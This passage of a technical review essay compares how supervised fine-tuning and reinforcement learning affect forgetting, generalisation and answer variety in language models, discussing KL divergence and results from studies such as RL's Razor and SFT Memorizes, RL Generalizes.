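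They then gave the policy two bell curves, one near the old peak and one at 0.5, some way short of the new peak. Under forward KL, the second curve stretched towards the new peak and gained probability from the first, so the overlap with the old peak fell by 0.12. Under reverse KL, the second curve moved to the new peak and the first hardly changed. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the policy with two curves, since it already has many separate kinds of behaviour.

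However, the comparison changes the target as well as the direction of KL. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the forward-KL objective fits data from the new peak alone, while the reverse-KL objective fits a mixture that includes the old one. At the forward-KL optimum, the policy would have no probability left on the old peak. Reverse KL would be just as destructive if the new peak were its only target, because the policy's first curve lies ten standard deviations from that peak and an output from that curve would incur a penalty of about 50 nats. Forward KL would preserve both peaks if it were given samples from both. The illustration is therefore better evidence for including old behaviour in the target than for either direction of KL.

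The asymmetry is still partly realistic. The target distribution in KL-penalised reinforcement learning is a reweighted version of the reference model, so it contains old behaviour, though only on the new task's prompts. But in this picture, the policy trained with reverse KL also began to forget when Chen and colleagues moved the new peak further from its second curve.

### The experiments in *RL's Razor*

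A single comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning can mislead, because how much each method forgets depends on its settings. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, therefore trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each achieved between performance on the new task and on old ones. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot, to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

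As the new skill improved, performance on the old tasks stayed almost level with reinforcement learning, which was run without a KL penalty, but fell with SFT. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss on the old tasks. In a separate comparison of SFT on the chemistry questions, Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off, so greater size did not remove it.

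Benchmark scores can fall just because a model has changed its answer format, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. Similarity to the base model, where 1 means unchanged, was 0.94 for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 0.56 for an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task. At least some of the change under SFT was therefore more than a change in answer format.

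Other comparisons also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with SFT. In *GFT* (2026), SFT on mathematics lowered a small model's scores on other benchmarks, while GRPO largely preserved them. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when robot models learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, and much more when they learn by SFT. Reinforcement learning can be slower, though. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), it preserved more of the attention heads that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model relied on for its earlier abilities, but SFT learned the new science questions faster.

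### Does distance from the base model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under any training method. Because this required hundreds of complete runs, they used a small network and two sets of images. The network first learned to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, where any even label counts as correct for an even digit. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

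This task has many equally good solutions, some much closer to the starting network than others. Suppose the network gives an even digit an even label 90% of the time, split equally among 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. It can become perfectly accurate by dropping the odd labels and keeping all five even ones, with a KL(policy || base) of only 0.11 nats. If the SFT data instead label every even digit "0", as in one version of the experiment, copying them results in a KL of 1.71 nats with no gain in accuracy over the first solution.

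The best predictor of forgetting was KL(base || policy), measured on the new task. A single curve of this quantity, fitted to both SFT and reinforcement learning, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL(policy || base) explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language-model experiments, KL(base || policy) explained 71%.

They also tested the idea by calculating the perfectly accurate labelling closest to the starting network and using it as SFT data. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. In this setting, forgetting therefore depended on the distribution the network learned, and SFT could learn one close to the starting network's if the training data followed it.

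The relationship between KL and forgetting is weaker in other language-model experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, which means KL accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. KL is especially hard to compare between tasks. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GRPO on Countdown gave a KL of 34.9 and lowered performance on other tasks by 0.9 points, while one form of SFT on MMLU gave a KL of only 3.0 and lowered it by 14.0 points.

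*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared six training methods and found a moderate positive correlation between KL on the new task and forgetting on one dataset, but an often negative correlation on another. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no association under GRPO, although its KL penalty kept the policy near the base model, so KL varied little. KL on the new task is a useful warning sign of forgetting within one task, but the relationship doesn't hold in general.

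### The model's own answers or the reward?

Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary SFT in two ways that could explain its better retention. It trains on the policy's own answers, and it pushes down the bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers from other models | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |
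| The policy's own current answers | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |

Both methods in the bottom row retained old abilities well and stayed closer to the original model in KL divergence. SimPO forgot about as much as SFT, so learning from mistakes does not explain why the bottom-row methods forgot less. The method at the bottom left is hard to classify as reward or imitation learning, because it amounts to SFT on the current policy's correct answers.

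Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by making SFT more on-policy. The model still forgot a lot when they trained it on correct answers that the base model had generated before training began. When the current policy generated fresh answers at the start of each epoch, SFT reached similar or higher accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. Developers could therefore get much of the benefit without generating new text at every step.

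The first version's failure is surprising, because SFT on a base model's own correct answers should cause little forgetting. Those answers follow Dymetman's filtered model, the always-correct distribution closest to the base model. But Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per question and trained on the correct ones for two epochs, so the network may have fit those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. The KL measurements support this explanation. On MMLU, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended at a KL of 3.0 after SFT on its own initial answers and 0.4 after GRPO.

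These results suggest that on-policy distillation should also retain old abilities well, even though it is a form of imitation. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* describes a supporting 2026 follow-up by Shenfeld and others, in which the teacher sees demonstrations in its prompt and guides the student on text the student wrote. This reduces forgetting without any explicit reward. A teacher whose preferences are far from the student's could still change the student a lot. Self-distillation of this kind can also destroy variety, as it did in Zucchet and Linderman's experiment with Olmo 3.

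### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

A related dispute concerns new versions of the trained task. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model combines four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10, and in the test they count as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model gives directions such as "north" during training and "left" in the test. The prompt states the rules each time. These are the success rates under the new rules, with accuracy per step for navigation:

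| Task | Before | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

PPO's gains on the card game were modest and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from an automatic checker. On the text version, the gain was 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.5 with one. Most of the gap between PPO and SFT comes from SFT making the model worse. The starting model could already follow "left" and "right" fairly reliably, so its failure after SFT reflects forgetting as much as poor generalisation.

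SFT was also necessary for PPO's success. Chu and colleagues started PPO from a model that had already had some SFT, because the base model's rambling answers gave PPO nothing to reinforce. Starting from a heavily overfitted SFT model didn't work either, because PPO could not restore the model's ability to follow new rules.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute the failure to training prompts that never change. If a jack counts as 10 in every prompt, the model can ignore that rule and still get every training example right. They tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT on the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model never succeeded when the prompt required numbers instead. When they scored its answers to the new prompt by the old rules, it succeeded 93% of the time, so it had kept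 its skill at the puzzle and was ignoring the instructions.

They therefore varied the names of the moves and the values of the cards during training, and separately added worked reasoning to the answers. The table gives success rates for the Qwen model:

| Training | Sokoban, original moves | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards as 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
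| SFT on answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT, varied prompts and reasoning | 100% | 98% | 40% | 89% |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 80% |

The model learned from varied prompts to use the instructions, and reasoning helped it with harder problems. This is strong evidence that the SFT objective does not inherently cause memorisation.

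Lin and colleagues' study is weaker evidence that SFT matches reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen model that they had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, and they chose the best checkpoints by average score on tests that included the new rules. They report no GRPO run with varied prompts. The GRPO baseline was also weak, since the Llama model's run reached only 43% even on the original Sokoban task. GRPO still beat SFT by 37% to 23% on one of the hardest tests, which required the Llama model to combine five cards.

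Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, ask whether the two methods had comparable amounts of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. GRPO raised the average on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse, whether its answers came from a larger model or from the model trained with GRPO, but it used one correct answer per problem, while GRPO had generated eight answers for each.

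When Hou and colleagues used SFT to train a model on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as GRPO had produced, it came close to GRPO on the other tests. It matched GRPO when they added about 98,000 incorrect answers, perhaps because many of these still contain correct steps. The best mixture at this scale beat GRPO. To see what the extra data contributed, they had another model label the methods in each solution. It found 138 methods, most of them rare, and larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. Variety in the SFT data may therefore help a model on new tasks as well as making its answers more varied.

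But 90% of the data in the best mixture came from the model trained with GRPO, so a developer would have to run reinforcement learning first. Some of the tests also seem to measure format as much as reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the GRPO model 45.7%, and the model trained on single answers from the larger model 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so 1.1% probably means the scoring software could not find an answer in most replies.

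### Close to the starting model but less varied

Shenfeld and colleagues also present a theorem that the policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(policy || base). If the policy can represent any distribution, this is again the filtered model, which keeps the base model's mix of correct answers. If real runs behaved this way, training with automatic checks would hardly reduce the variety of correct methods.

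The proof assumes that the policy fits each reweighted distribution almost exactly before the next reweighting. Ordinary training takes only a small step towards it. In the earlier example of four answers, small policy-gradient steps concentrated probability on the correct answer that was initially most common. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not meet the theorem's conditions.

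A policy can lose variety in this way and still stay close to its starting point. Suppose a base model solves a problem by four correct methods, which it uses 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time. One policy comes to use the first method 97% of the time and the others 1% each. Another keeps all four methods in their original proportions, but begins 99% of its answers with a stock sentence that the base model used 10% of the time:

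| Policy | KL(base \|\| policy) | KL(policy \|\| base) | Effective number of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Mostly one method | 0.46 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| New opening sentence | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The policy that has nearly stopped using three methods has a much smaller KL divergence from the base model, in both directions, than the one that has only changed its opening. Even a policy that always used the first method would have a KL(policy || base) of log(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. Collapsing onto an answer that was already common adds little KL divergence, and policy-gradient training tends to move the policy toward such answers.

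A model that kept all its old skills may still have narrowed to a single way of doing the new task. The KL values in the retention experiments are too coarse to rule this out. The smallest that Chen and colleagues report is 0.4, for GRPO on MMLU, which is about as large as the change in the second row. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they measured forgetting by accuracy on other tasks and did not check how many different answers a model could still give.
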